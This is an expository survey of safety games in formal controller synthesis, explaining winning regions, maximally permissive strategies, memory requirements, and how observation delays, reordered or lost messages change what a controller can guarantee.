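# Safety Games with Delayed Observations and Bounded Memory

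## Safety games without delay

A safety game is a mathematical model of control in which two players, a controller and its environment, take turns moving on a finite graph. The controller must avoid a set of unsafe states forever, whatever the environment does. Computer scientists use these games to construct provably correct controllers.

The classical theory assumes that the controller sees the current state of the game when it acts, but in practice it often does not. A car's cameras and vision software may register a pedestrian half a second after she steps off the kerb, and the car must still never hit her. Chen, Fränzle and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision and delays are the parents of failure*, trace such delays to sensors, actuators, signal processing, and the networks over which cars exchange data. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, studies the same problem with a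 simulated car, as part of work on shields, components that correct an agent's unsafe actions at runtime. Both start from the solution of the game without delay, so we describe that game first.

### Game graphs, plays and strategies

Chen and colleagues define a game graph as having finitely many states, each belonging to either the controller or the environment. In a controller state, the controller picks an available action, which leads to exactly one environment state. In an environment state, the environment picks any successor in the graph, and the turn passes back to the controller. A round is one controller action followed by one environment move. Every state has at least one successor, so the players never get stuck. A play is the infinite path they trace from a fixed initial state.

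Marking a set U of the graph's states as unsafe turns the graph into a safety game. The controller loses as soon as the play reaches U, and wins if the play never does.

A strategy for the controller assigns a non-empty set of available actions to every finite history of play that ends in a controller state. If the set contains several actions, the controller can take any of them. A strategy is winning if every play that follows it avoids U, whatever moves the environment makes. The model contains no probabilities, so a rare environment move counts as much as a frequent one. It also makes no difference whether the environment is hostile or erratic.

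A very simplified street gives a small example. The car has three actions (fast, slow and stop) and the game has five controller states:

- Clear: no pedestrian is near the road.
- Ready: a pedestrian stands at the kerb and the car is slow or stationary.
- Rushed: a pedestrian stands at the kerb and the car is fast.
- Skidding: the car has braked hard and lost its grip.
- Hit: the car has struck the pedestrian. This is the only unsafe state.

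The table lists the states to which the environment can take the play after each action.

| State | fast | slow | stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Clear or Rushed | Clear or Ready | Clear or Ready |
| Ready | Clear or Hit | Clear or Hit | Clear or Ready |
| Rushed | Clear or Hit | Clear or Hit | Ready or Skidding |
| Skidding | Ready or Hit | Ready or Hit | Ready or Hit |
| Hit | Hit | Hit | Hit |

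Strictly speaking, each cell represents a separate environment state, in which the environment chooses one of the cell's entries. Omitting these states makes no substantive difference, as Chen and colleagues remark about the two ways of drawing a game.

### Working backwards from the unsafe states

Solving the game means finding the states from which the controller can stay safe forever. The standard method works backwards from the unsafe states. Plays can't be checked one by one, since there are usually infinitely many of them and each is infinitely long.

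Let E₀ be the set U itself. Given a set Eᵢ, form Eᵢ₊₁ by keeping everything in Eᵢ and adding two kinds of state:

- every environment state with at least one successor in Eᵢ;
- every controller state in which all available actions lead into Eᵢ.

The rule says "at least one" for the environment's moves because the environment can choose a bad one, and "all" for the controller's actions because the controller can avoid the bad ones if any other action is available. Eᵢ therefore contains exactly the states from which the environment can force a visit to U within i moves. The sets never shrink and the graph is finite, so eventually a pass adds no new states. The final set E is a fixed point of the rule and contains every state from which the environment can force a visit to U in any number of moves.

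In the street example, we combine the two halves of a round into one step for convenience. A controller state then joins the set if every action available there has at least one possible outcome already in the set.

1. The computation starts with Hit.
2. Skidding joins in the first pass, because all three actions may end in Hit. Rushed does not join yet: stopping there leads to Ready or Skidding, and neither was in the set when the pass began.
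3. Rushed joins in the second pass. Driving on may end in Hit, and stopping may end in Skidding.
4. The third pass adds nothing. From Clear the car can go slow or stop, and from Ready it can stop, and none of these choices risks Rushed, Skidding or Hit.

The environment can therefore force a collision within one round from Skidding and within two from Rushed. In Rushed, no collision has happened yet, and none will if the road is dry or the pedestrian is patient, but the controller can no longer guarantee safety.

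Ehlers and Moldovan (2012), in *Sparse Positional Strategies for Safety Games*, instead start with all states and delete those that break a rule. A controller state stays only while at least one of its successors remains, and an environment state stays only while all of its successors remain. The remaining states form the largest set of safe states that the environment cannot leave and the controller need not leave.

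A naive implementation re-examines the whole graph in every pass, and there can be as many passes as states. The textbook *Games on Graphs* (Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre et al., 2023) gives an algorithm that avoids this repetition with counters. For each controller state, the algorithm counts the edges that lead into the set found so far, and it adds the state once all its edges do. It adds an environment state as soon as one edge leads into the set. Since each state is added at most once, the algorithm handles each edge at most once and runs in O(m) time, where m is the number of edges. This bound treats adding one to a counter as a single step; on a Turing machine, there is an extra factor of order log n, where n is the number of states. Fijalkow (2026), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the printed edition, calls this linear-time algorithm the most fundamental result in the book.

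### The winning region and its strategies

The states outside E form the winning region W, from which the controller can stay safe forever. In the street example, W consists of Clear and Ready. Every controller state in W has at least one action that leads to a state in W, and every environment move from a state in W also ends in W. Otherwise, the computation would have added the state to E before stopping.

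These properties give the controller a winning strategy, which is to choose an action that keeps the play in W at each of its states in W. The environment cannot leave W, and W contains no unsafe state, so the play is safe forever. The strategy is memoryless, meaning that it depends only on the state the controller sees and not on how the play got there. In Ready, for example, the controller can choose the same action whether the car arrived by driving slowly from Clear or by recovering from a skid.

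The environment has an equally simple strategy from the states that joined. From a state that joined in pass i, it can always force the next state to be one that joined earlier, so the play reaches U after finitely many moves. Therefore, from each state, exactly one player has a winning strategy, a property called determinacy.

The two players cannot both have winning strategies from the same state, because playing the two against each other would produce a play that both reaches U and avoids it. Determinacy also requires that at least one of them has a winning strategy, which is harder to show. If the controller has none, each of its strategies fails against some behaviour of the environment, but that behaviour could be different for each strategy. The backward computation yields a single environment strategy that defeats all of them. Once the controller sees the state late, such a strategy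 need not exist, and in some games neither player can be sure of winning.

The controller usually has many winning strategies. In Clear, for example, the car may go slow or stop, and either choice keeps it in W. The maximally permissive strategy allows, in each controller state of W, every action that stays in W. It is a winning strategy, and it allows every action that any winning strategy allows. Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz give a short proof in *Permissive strategies*. If a strategy allowed an action that leaves W, the environment could then force a visit to U, so the strategy would not be winning. Every winning strategy must therefore stay in W, and the maximally permissive one forbids only actions that leave W. It is unique except in states that no play reaches, since two maximally permissive strategies would each have to allow everything the other allows.

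Once W is known, the strategy can be written down by checking each edge once more, so the total running time remains linear in the size of the graph. *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (2023) expresses the strategy as a list of prohibitions. The controller must never take an edge that leaves W, and may do anything else. For the street, the list prohibits three moves: going fast in Clear, going fast in Ready, and going slow in Ready.

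Bernet and colleagues give two practical reasons for wanting a permissive strategy. If a fault makes one action temporarily unavailable, the controller may still have another safe one. An engineer who later refines the controller, for example to save fuel, can choose among all the safe options. This freedom also makes permissive strategies useful for shields.

They also show that any game with a maximally permissive strategy, meaning a winning strategy that includes every other, is essentially a safety game, in the sense that one can relabel its states as safe or unsafe and keep the same strategy. A courier robot that must eventually deliver a parcel shows why other games can lack such a strategy. The robot can wait one round first, or a hundred, and still win. A strategy that included all of these options would have to allow waiting in every round, so it would also allow waiting forever,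 which loses. Safety games avoid this problem because any violation happens after finitely many moves. However, they cannot require that something eventually happens, such as a car reaching its destination, so a car that always stops in Clear wins the street game.

### When safety depends on the history

Memoryless strategies suffice because "unsafe" is a property of single states. Many natural requirements depend on earlier moves as well. For example, the rule "never do both a and b" allows either action alone, so doing b violates it only if a has already happened. Colcombet, Fijalkow and Horn (2022) determine exactly how much memory such rules require in *Playing Safe, Ten Years Later*.

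Each edge of the graph has a colour, so a play produces an infinite sequence of colours. A safety objective is a set of forbidden finite colour sequences, defined independently of any particular graph. The controller wins if no initial part of the play's colour sequence is in that set. W₀ is the set of infinite colour sequences that meet the objective.

A strategy's memory is the number of states of a finite machine that reads the play and guides the controller, so a memoryless strategy has one memory state. The controller needs more than one in the following game. The colours are a, b and c, and the objective is that a and b must not both occur. The environment moves first, along an edge coloured a or b, and both edges lead to the same controller state. The controller must then choose a or b, after which only c follows. It wins by copying the environment. A memoryless strategy makes the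 same choice after either opening, so it loses against one of them. Two memory states are enough: "a has occurred" and "b has occurred".

The general theorem compares histories by what they still permit. For a finite colour sequence w, the left quotient of W₀ by w is the set of all infinite continuations that keep the whole sequence within the objective. If w already breaks the rule, the quotient is empty, and one leaves it out. In the example three non-empty quotients remain:

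- after only c, every sequence that does not contain both a and b;
- after an a, every sequence without b;
- after a b, every sequence without a.

The first quotient contains the other two, since a sequence that lacks one of the two letters cannot contain both. The second and third are incomparable because the sequence of all a's belongs to only one of them, and the sequence of all b's belongs only to the other. An antichain is a set of quotients in which no member contains another, and the largest antichain here has two members.

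The theorem states that the number of memory states the controller needs, in the worst case over all graphs, equals the size of the largest antichain of left quotients. If the controller can win on a graph, it can win with that many memory states, and at least one graph requires that many.

For one half of the proof, a machine that tracked the current quotient would work, but in the example it would use three memory states, one more than necessary. If every continuation permitted after one history is also permitted after another, then a strategy that is safe after the first history is also safe after the second, so the controller can treat the second as if it were the first. It only has to distinguish histories whose quotients are incomparable. The other half uses an antichain with K members to build a game like the copying game. The environment plays one of K histories, the controller picks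 one of K options, and the environment then plays a continuation that is harmless only if the option matches the history. With fewer than K memory states, the controller must pick the same option after two different histories, so the environment can win after at least one of them.

The theorem assumes that either each state has finitely many outgoing edges or every chain of quotients ordered by containment has a smallest member. Finite graphs always satisfy the first condition. The theorem fails without one of these conditions. Colcombet and colleagues describe a game in which the environment picks a number and the controller must answer with one at least as large. The largest antichain has three members, but the controller needs infinite memory because a finite machine can give only finitely many different answers.

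The amount of memory this requires varies greatly between games. Suppose there are k colours and the controller must ensure that at least one of them never occurs. The copying game is the case k = 2. The largest antichain has as many members as there are ways to choose half of the k colours (rounding down), which is 3 for three colours and 252 for ten. If the controller must instead keep a battery's charge from falling below zero, there are infinitely many quotients, because the charge can take infinitely many values. But more charge permits everything that less charge permits, so the quotients form a single chain. The largest antichain therefore has one member, and the controller needs no memory.

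A larger graph can always take the place of memory. If there are finitely many quotients, we can replace each state with pairs of that state and the current quotient, and mark a pair as unsafe when its quotient is empty. The objective is then to avoid a set of unsafe states, so the method of the previous sections applies and gives a memoryless strategy. Whether a strategy is memoryless therefore depends on how much of the history the graph's states record.

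### Memoryless strategies can still be large

A memoryless strategy is a table with one entry per controller state, and the table can be very large. Geeraerts, Goossens and Stainer (2014), in *Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games*, point out that in many applications a program generates the game graph from a short description, such as a formula in temporal logic or a set of tasks for a multiprocessor scheduler. The graph is at least exponentially larger than the description, so an algorithm that takes linear time in the size of the graph takes at least exponential time in the size of the description, and the strategy table is too big for an embedded device.

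Geeraerts and colleagues use a counting game as their running example. Two players take turns moving one or two balls from a heap of eight into an urn, and whoever moves last loses. The winning strategy is to leave the urn with 1, 4 or 7 balls, which is always one more than a multiple of three. A table of this strategy needs a line for each winning position, so with eight million balls it would have millions of lines, although the same rule would still work. To exploit such regularities, Geeraerts and colleagues define when one state is at least as hard for the controller as another. They then store the strategy only for the hardest winning states, from which the controller can work out the rest.

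Shrinking the table without such regularities is much harder than solving the game. One can choose a strategy that keeps the play out of many states, then drop the entries for those states. Geeraerts and colleagues prove that deciding whether a table of a given size suffices is NP-complete, so the problem has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP. According to Ehlers and Moldovan, even finding a table within a constant factor of the smallest is NP-hard.

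In *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder*, a survey of strategy complexity, Randour (2025) questions whether the number of memory states is a good measure of simplicity. For a robot that has to reach the centre of a square grid, a table needs an entry for every cell, while a small decision tree that tests the robot's coordinates works for grids of any size. Both represent memoryless strategies, so counting memory states does not distinguish them. The measure can also overstate complexity. A strategy that repeats one action N times before taking another needs N + 1 memory states as a finite machine, but an engineer would implement it with a single counter.

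## What a delay does to the game

Every strategy described so far assumes that the controller sees the current state when it acts. In the street game, the car can therefore see whether it is in Clear, where it may drive slowly, or in Ready, where it may not. If the car sees each state one round late, it can no longer tell the two apart in time, so it needs an action that is safe in both.

A delay changes only the controller's information. The game graph, including its states, moves and unsafe set U, stays the same. We therefore distinguish two states at every turn. The observed state is the latest one the controller has seen, and the current state is the one in which its next action takes effect. Under a delay of δ rounds, the current state comes δ rounds after the observed state. When δ = 0, they are the same state and the game is the ordinary one.

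### Play under a constant delay

Rounds are numbered from 0, and the state of round i is the controller state in which that round begins. Under delay δ, the controller chooses its action in round i knowing only the states of rounds 0 to i − δ and its own earlier actions, so it does not know the environment's last δ moves. With δ = 2, it chooses its action in round 5 after seeing the states up to round 3. Its actions in rounds 3 and 4 are latent, meaning it has chosen them but not yet seen their effects.

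The observed state and the latent actions narrow down the current state, but usually leave several possibilities. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano et al., 2023) models a pedestrian who can walk one metre in any direction in each half-second round. If the car sees her two rounds late, she may be anywhere within two metres of where it saw her, and the car's next action must be safe for all of these positions.

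The controller chooses its first δ actions, in rounds 0 to δ − 1, without any observation, and sees the state of round 0 only in round δ. If the initial state is fixed, this observation adds no information, so the first δ + 1 actions cannot depend on anything the environment does, as Fränzle, Kröger and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Existence of Reactive Strategies Resilient to Delay*. Cano Córdoba lets the environment move first, so the first controller state can vary. The first observation then gives the controller new information, and only the first δ actions are independent of the environment.

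A strategy under delay δ accordingly has two parts:

- a non-empty set of opening sequences, each consisting of δ actions;
- a rule that assigns a non-empty set of actions to every history the controller may have seen.

Chen and colleagues also require the strategy to be playable, meaning that every action it prescribes must be available in the current state. They need this condition because the controller commits to an action before it knows which actions will be available. A strategy wins under delay δ if it is playable and every play that follows it avoids U. *You May Delay, but Time Will Not* (Larsen and Zimmermann, 2025) avoids the problem of unavailable actions by adding a losing state to which they all lead.

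In the street game, suppose the car starts in Clear with a delay of one round. It knows the initial state, so its first action can be slow or stop. Either action leads to Clear or Ready, and the car must choose its second action without knowing which. Only stop is safe in both states. Stopping again leads to Clear or Ready, so the car faces the same choice in every later round and must stop each time. The car can still guarantee safety, but it can no longer drive slowly when the road is clear.

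With a small change to the game, the car can no longer win under a delay. On a busier street, a car that stops in Clear is hit from behind, so stopping there leads to Hit. Without a delay, the car still wins by going slow in Clear and stopping in Ready. With a delay of one round, it must go slow in the first round and then has no safe second action, because stopping fails if the state is Clear and driving on fails if it is Ready.

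The delay does not affect the environment's strategies. The environment still responds to the current state, but it cannot see the latent actions. Chen and colleagues justify this by noting that the environment has no access to the inside of the sensors, actuators and network where those actions are waiting. (In delay games, a different model, one player does see the other's moves in advance.)

Chen et al. and Fränzle et al. count delay in single moves, two per round. Halving their figures and rounding up gives the delay in rounds, so delays of three and four moves both become two rounds. Rounding up loses nothing if the controller remembers its last observed action. Under an odd delay, the latest state the controller sees is an environment state, which it could have worked out from the controller state just before and the action it took there.

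### Late observations and late actions

A delay can make a controller's observations late or its actions late. Larsen and Zimmermann give examples of late actions. A large motor needs time to speed up, a control signal needs time to reach a distant drone, and a chemical plant may run safety checks before it carries out a command.

Chen and colleagues show with a timing argument that only the sum of the observation delay and the action delay matters. Suppose observations reach the controller after m rounds and its commands take effect after n rounds. The controller receives the state of round t in round t + m and responds at once, so its action takes effect in round t + m + n. The same state therefore determines the same action however the total is divided between m and n.

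For example, suppose sensing takes two rounds and braking takes one. The car's state in round 10 reaches the controller in round 12, and the brakes respond in round 13. If sensing were instant and braking took three rounds, the controller would issue its command in round 10 and the brakes would still respond in round 13. The car would move the same way in both cases.

The argument requires the opening actions to be blind, meaning that they don't depend on any observation. If braking takes three rounds, no command based on an observation can reach the brakes before round 3, so someone must load the actions for rounds 0, 1 and 2 in advance. If sensing takes three rounds instead, the controller issues these same three actions itself without having seen anything.

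A single number δ is therefore enough to describe the delay, and one can assign it to the actions or the observations, whichever is more convenient. Larsen and Zimmermann assign all of it to the actions for technical reasons, and Cano Córdoba assigns it to the observations.

### Why a shorter delay cannot hurt

If the controller can win under some delay, it can also win under every shorter one, because it can simply wait before using what it sees. Suppose that it has a winning strategy for a delay of δ′ rounds, and that its actual delay δ is shorter. It then plays as follows:

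1. It picks one opening sequence of the old strategy and plays it in rounds 0 to δ′ − 1. Observations start to arrive in round δ, but it only stores them.
2. In each later round i, it applies the old rule to the states of rounds 0 to i − δ′. It has these states, since it has already seen everything up to round i − δ.

A controller with a winning strategy for a longer delay can also win under a shorter one by ignoring the states it would not yet have seen under the longer delay. For instance, if the strategy is for a delay of four rounds and the actual delay is one, the controller has seen the state of round 9 by round 10 but uses only the states up to round 6. Every resulting play could also have occurred under the longer delay with the original strategy, so it avoids U and uses only available actions.

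Cano Córdoba gives an equivalent definition of delay from which this property follows almost immediately. A controller with delay δ is an ordinary controller whose choice does not depend on its last δ observations. A controller that ignores its last four observations also ignores its last one, so every strategy for a delay of four rounds is also a strategy for a delay of one.

The converse is false, because on the busier street the controller wins without a delay but not with a delay of one round. By monotonicity, it cannot win there with any longer delay either. So in any given game, the controller can win under every delay, only under delays up to some maximum, or under none.

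Monotonicity also lets an engineer round a fractional delay up to a whole number of rounds. If a round lasts half a second and the actual delay is 0.8 seconds, the engineer can design the controller for a delay of two rounds. Overestimating the delay may make the controller more cautious than necessary, or make a winnable game look unwinnable, but a strategy that wins under the longer delay is still safe under the actual one.

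### Messages that arrive out of order

So far every observation has arrived after exactly δ rounds, but real networks are less regular. Chen and colleagues give the example of radio messages between cars, which can collide. The sender then retransmits, so a later message may arrive before an earlier one. After too many failed attempts, the sender stops retrying and the message never arrives.

Suppose messages can arrive in any order, but never more than δ rounds late. Each message must carry a timestamp that gives the round in which its state arose. The controller stores each message until that state is exactly δ rounds old, so it can use one state per round, in the right order, as if the delay were constant. Any strategy that wins under a constant delay of δ therefore wins here too.

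Conversely, a strategy that wins whatever the network does must also win under a constant delay, because the network is allowed to deliver every message exactly δ rounds late. Chen and colleagues apply the same method to commands by labelling each one with the round in which it is due and having the actuator hold it until then.

Storing early messages wastes fresh information. A controller that used this information might be able to allow more actions, but it could not win a game that it loses under the constant delay, because a guarantee has to cover the case in which every message is as late as possible. This would change if the delays were modelled with probabilities. Chen, Fränzle and colleagues point out in *What's to Come is Still Unsure* (2018), the first version of their work, that the expected delay is then shorter than the maximum, which makes control easier, but they leave the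 calculation to future research.

### Messages that never arrive

If messages can be lost, storing the ones that arrive early is not enough, because the state that the strategy needs may never arrive. Instead, whenever the controller receives a state, it can choose an action for the current round and further actions for the following rounds in case nothing newer arrives.

Consider the original street, with instant messages of which no two in a row disappear. After each message, the car needs one action for the present round and one in reserve:

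- If it sees Clear, it goes slow now and plans to stop in the next round.
- If it sees Ready, it stops now and plans to stop again.

Going slow in Clear leads to Clear or Ready, and stopping is safe in both, so a missing message does no harm. If the next message arrives, the car discards the reserve action and makes a new plan. The car can therefore sometimes drive slowly, whereas a constant delay of one round would force it to stop in every round after the first.

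In general, suppose the controller's latest information can be at most δ rounds old. When a state arrives j rounds old, the controller needs a plan for the current round and the next δ − j rounds. The plan must also keep to states from which the controller can still win if later information is δ rounds old. Suppose our car could turn into the busier street. It must not turn, even though it could win there without a delay, because the next message may disappear and leave it with no safe action. Chen and colleagues satisfy this condition by restricting their strategies for short delays to states from which the controller can also win under the longest delay.

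They combine these results in an equivalence theorem. For a given safety game and a delay of δ rounds, the following three statements are either all true or all false:

- The controller can win under a constant delay of δ.
- The controller can win when timestamped messages arrive in any order, provided that every message arrives within δ rounds.
- The controller can win when messages may also disappear, provided that in every round the newest state it has received is at most δ rounds old.

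Chen and colleagues describe the third condition as a maximum message delay of δ rounds and at most δ consecutive losses, but delays and losses add up. With δ = 2, the state of round 0 may arrive in round 2, the next two messages may be lost, and the state of round 3 may arrive only in round 5. In round 4, the newest state is four rounds old, twice the supposed limit.

If messages take at most d rounds to arrive and at most k in a row are lost, the newest state the controller knows can be up to d + k rounds old. A strategy for a constant delay of d + k is therefore enough. It is not always necessary, because when k is positive, a message must get through after at most k losses, and the controller's information cannot stay d + k rounds old forever.

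The following timeline shows the method for d = 2 and k = 1, which gives δ = 3. The message about round 12 never arrives.

| Round | Message received | Newest state known | Age in rounds | New plan covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | State of round 11 | Round 11 | 0 | Rounds 11 to 14 |
| 12 | State of round 10 | Round 11 | 1 | No new plan |
| 13 | None | Round 11 | 2 | No new plan |
| 14 | None | Round 11 | 3 | No new plan |
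| 15 | State of round 13 | Round 13 | 2 | Rounds 15 and 16 |
| 16 | State of round 14 | Round 14 | 2 | Rounds 16 and 17 |

In round 12, the controller sees from the timestamp that the message is older than what it already knows, so it keeps its plan. In round 14, it uses the last action of that plan. Its information is now three rounds old, as it would be under a constant delay of three rounds. The state of round 13 arrives just in time for a new plan. To make that plan, the controller also needs the actions it took in rounds 13 and 14, because they determine where the play can be in round 15.

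Lost commands require a similar precaution. Chen and colleagues have the controller send a batch of future actions in every round, and the actuator stores them. If the controller fixes each action k rounds before it is due and repeats it in every message until then, k + 1 messages contain that action. At most k messages in a row are lost, so at least one arrives in time. However, the controller must decide k rounds earlier, which adds k to the total delay.

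The theorem guarantees safety only if delays stay within the assumed maximum. If a radio link fails for longer than that, the plan runs out of actions.

### Other meanings of delay

In a delayed safety game, the controller cannot choose the delay and must keep acting on out-of-date information. In timed games, which use clocks to measure continuous time, "delay" usually means a player's choice to wait before its next action, and both players always know the current state.

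Larsen and Zimmermann combine the two ideas in a timed game whose control actions take effect late. In their example, a box on a conveyor belt passes through four stations and spends 8 to 10 seconds at each. A piston must push the box off the belt while it is at the fourth station. The controller can order a push 13 or 22 seconds ahead.

When the box arrives at the second station, it will reach the fourth after at most 20 seconds and leave it after at least 24, so an order placed at that moment with a 22-second lead time is certain to succeed. If the box could spend as little as 6 seconds at a station, it might leave the fourth after only 18 seconds, or not reach it until 20. No moment for placing the order would then be certain to work, and Larsen and Zimmermann report that no strategy can guarantee success.

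They also prove that no algorithm can solve all such games if the number of pending actions is unlimited. The queue of pending actions can then serve as a computer's unlimited memory, so an algorithm that solved every such game could also decide whether an arbitrary program halts, which is impossible. If the queue has a fixed limit, an algorithm can solve the games in doubly exponential time. The round-based game has such a limit because exactly δ actions are pending at any time after the opening.

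Supervisory control theory, which dates from the early 1980s, has its own way of modelling delay. It studies discrete-event systems, such as production lines, which generate one event after another. A supervisor can prevent some events but not others. *Delay-robust supervisory control of discrete-event systems with bounded communication delays* (Park and Cho, 2006) considers supervisors that work over a network, where a series of uncontrollable events can occur before a control action takes effect. According to Chen and colleagues, Park and Cho's model allows only one controllable event to be pending at a time, whereas a delayed safety game can have many pending actions.

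Papers also measure delay in different units. Some work on supervisory control limits the delay to a number of events, while *Distributed Nonblocking Supervisory Control of Timed Discrete-Event Systems with Communication Delays* (2023) measures it in clock ticks. The two measures can differ because many events or none may occur between two ticks. In a safety game, every round contains exactly one environment move, so a delay of δ rounds always hides δ environment moves.

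Despite these differences, researchers in supervisory control also deal with network delays and losses. *Networked Supervisor Synthesis Against Lossy Channels with Bounded Network Delays* (2021) translates the problem with delays and losses into an ordinary problem without a network. *CA-Observability of Discrete Event Systems under Cyber Attacks* (2026) treats delays and losses as unavoidable and adds deliberate attacks on the network. The equivalence theorem for safety games does not cover such attacks because it assumes that every message that arrives carries a true state and the correct timestamp.

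## Why remembering recent actions is enough

Memoryless strategies are enough in a safety game without a delay. Under a delay, the controller can't yet know the environment's last δ moves, but it can remember its own recent actions. Some games can only be won this way, but the controller never needs to remember anything else.

### The triangle game

Chen and colleagues use a small game to show that memoryless strategies can fail under a delay. The game has three controller states, c1, c2 and c3, and two actions, a and b. Play starts in c1. The table lists where each action can lead, following Fränzle and colleagues' graph of the same game.

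| State | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| c1 | c2 | c3 |
| c2 | c1 or c3 | unsafe |
| c3 | unsafe | c1 or c2 |

Without a delay, the controller wins by choosing a in c2, b in c3 and either action in c1.

With a delay of one round, the controller sees the state of the previous round, and its action must be safe in the present one. There are three cases:

- It sees c2. Its last action must have been a, since b would already have lost. The play is now in c1 or c3, and only b is safe in both.
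- It sees c3. Its last action must have been b, so the play is now in c1 or c2, and only a is safe in both.
- It sees c1. If its last action was a, the play is now in c2 and it needs a. If its last action was b, the play is now in c3 and it needs b.

A memoryless strategy loses because it always responds to c1 in the same way. Suppose it responds with a. The opening action must then also be a, because otherwise the play would be in c3 in round 1, where a is unsafe. So the play goes from c1 to c2, where the controller safely plays a, and the environment moves back to c1. In round 2, the controller sees c2 and plays b, which takes the play from c1 to c3. In round 3, it sees c1 again, plays a, and reaches the unsafe state. A strategy that responds to c1 with b loses in the same way, with c2 and c3 swapped.

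A controller that remembers one action can win by repeating its last action whenever it sees c1. The environment has no choice after c1, so the remembered action determines the current state. When the controller sees c2, it can't tell from its last action whether the environment moved to c1 or c3, but it still wins because b is safe in both.

Memory therefore removes only the uncertainty that comes from the controller's own actions. It would not help in the street game, because going slow and stopping in Clear lead to the same two states. It also isn't enough to win the triangle game under a delay of two rounds, because the controller must choose its first three actions without learning anything. If it starts with a, it must continue with a and then b. The play may then be in any of the three states, and no action is safe in both c2 and c3. Starting with b fails for the same reason.

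The controller could also remember past positions instead of its last action. Fränzle and colleagues give a winning strategy that depends on where the play was just before c1. If it came from c2, the controller responded to c2 with b, so the play must now be in c3. A controller with a fixed rule can always reconstruct its latent actions from past observations in this way, but storing the actions is simpler, since each action may depend on earlier ones and the controller may have to go back a long way.

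### Turning the delay into a queue

Chen and colleagues show how to turn any safety game with a delay into an ordinary one. They assign the whole delay to the actions, so the controller observes each state immediately, but its actions wait in a queue before taking effect. They then make the queue part of the state, so the controller can observe the full state of the new game.

Let S be the set of states and A the set of actions. A state of the queue game consists of a state s from S and a list a₁, …, a_δ of latent actions, with the oldest first. A round with a positive delay proceeds as follows:

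1. The controller adds a new action b to the end of the queue.
2. The oldest action, a₁, leaves the queue and takes effect in s.
3. The environment moves to a state s′, as the original graph allows.
4. The next round starts in s′ with the queue a₂, …, a_δ, b.

A state of the queue game is unsafe if s is unsafe or a₁ is not available in s. The game begins in an extra state, where the controller fills the queue with δ opening actions. The backward computation for ordinary safety games then applies unchanged.

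For the triangle game with a delay of one round, there are six combinations of state and latent action, apart from the extra starting state and the unsafe state. Chen and colleagues' solution allows the following actions:

| Observed state | Latent action | Possible current states | Allowed action |
|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | a | c2 | a |
| c1 | b | c3 | b |
| c2 | a | c1 or c3 | b |
| c2 | b | unsafe | none |
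| c3 | a | unsafe | none |
| c3 | b | c1 or c2 | a |

The reduction is correct because the controller chooses each action with the same information in both games. In round t of the queue game, it chooses the action that will take effect in round t + δ. In the delayed game, it chooses the action for round t + δ. In both cases, it knows the states of rounds 0 to t and all its earlier actions. Every strategy for one game is therefore also a strategy for the other, and it allows the same sequences of states and actions on the original graph.

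Suppose first that a strategy wins the queue game. Every play it allows in the delayed game corresponds to a play of the queue game, so each such play avoids U and uses only available actions. The strategy therefore wins the delayed game too.

For the converse, suppose that a strategy wins the delayed game. It is then safe in every play that the graph allows, including those in which the environment happens to guess all the latent actions correctly. In the queue game the environment can see the latent actions, but this does not make any new plays possible, so the strategy wins the queue game as well.

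Chatterjee and Doyen prove more generally, in *The Complexity of Partial-Observation Parity Games*, that whether a player can be certain of winning does not depend on what the opponent can see. However, the equivalence holds only for the controller's strategies, because an environment strategy that relies on seeing the queue can't be used in the delayed game.

### What the reduction implies

Since the queue game is an ordinary safety game, the controller can win it with a memoryless strategy if it can win at all. Such a strategy depends only on s and the contents of the queue, which in the delayed game are the observed state and the last δ actions. Full memory, μ = δ, is therefore always enough. The controller doesn't need older actions because the observed state already includes their effects. Cano Córdoba reaches the same conclusion and notes that some games need less memory or none.

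The queue game also has a maximally permissive strategy, which allows every opening sequence and every later action that keeps the play in the winning region. This strategy carries over to the delayed game, where it includes every other winning strategy.

For this to work, the strategy's rule must depend on the latent actions. Chen and colleagues first define a rule that depends only on the observed part of the play. Under that definition, the triangle game has no maximally permissive strategy for a delay of one round. The controller can open with a and then play a, or open with b and then play b. A strategy that included both options would have to allow a and b in the second round after either opening, so it would also allow a followed by b, which loses. Their algorithm computes the strategy one delay step at a time and avoids this problem by using a table that includes the latent actions.

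The disadvantage of the queue game is its size. There are |A|^δ possible queues, so the game has about |S| × |A|^δ states. For a graph with 1,000 states and 5 actions, the numbers are:

| Delay in rounds | Possible queues | States of the queue game |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 5 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 25 | 25,000 |
| 3 | 125 | 125,000 |
| 4 | 625 | 625,000 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 3,125,000 |
| 6 | 15,625 | 15,625,000 |

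The opening adds about 16,000 states at a delay of six rounds, which makes little difference. The number of edges and the running time of the linear-time algorithm both grow by roughly the same factor as the number of states. If solving the game without a delay took a millisecond, solving it with a delay of six rounds would take about 16 seconds, and with a delay of ten rounds nearly three hours.

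The exponent is the delay counted in rounds, so it also depends on how long each round lasts. With five actions and rounds of half a second, a half-second delay multiplies the number of states by 5. With rounds of a tenth of a second, the same delay lasts five rounds and multiplies the number of states by 3,125.

### Two measures of memory

Two common measures of a controller's memory are the length of its register, meaning the number of past actions or states it can store, and the number of states of a finite machine that guides the controller. Colcombet and colleagues use the second measure in their theorem on safety objectives. The two can differ greatly. A register that holds six actions, with five possibilities for each, takes up 14 bits, but as a finite machine it has 15,625 states, one for each possible content.

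Research on shields also uses register length. In *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) study rules about how a position changes over time, such as limits on speed, acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). Their model has no delay. Checking speed takes two consecutive positions, checking acceleration three and checking jerk four. A shield can store one position fewer because it considers each possible next position before it allows an action. They prove that, in general, it cannot store fewer than this. A shield for jerk therefore stores three positions, including the present one. On a road with 1,000 positions, that register has up to a billion possible contents.

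In a delayed game, a register of length δ is always enough, so the register needs to grow only linearly with the delay. The queue game also shows that a machine with |A|^δ memory states is enough, though a different machine might need far fewer.

Chen and colleagues state that, in the worst case, the number of memory states must grow exponentially with the delay. Their only argument is that one can generalise the triangle game by nesting triangles deeply inside each other. They do not describe the nested game or prove that it needs this much memory. It is also not obvious how to build this game, because the triangle game itself can't be won with a delay of two rounds.

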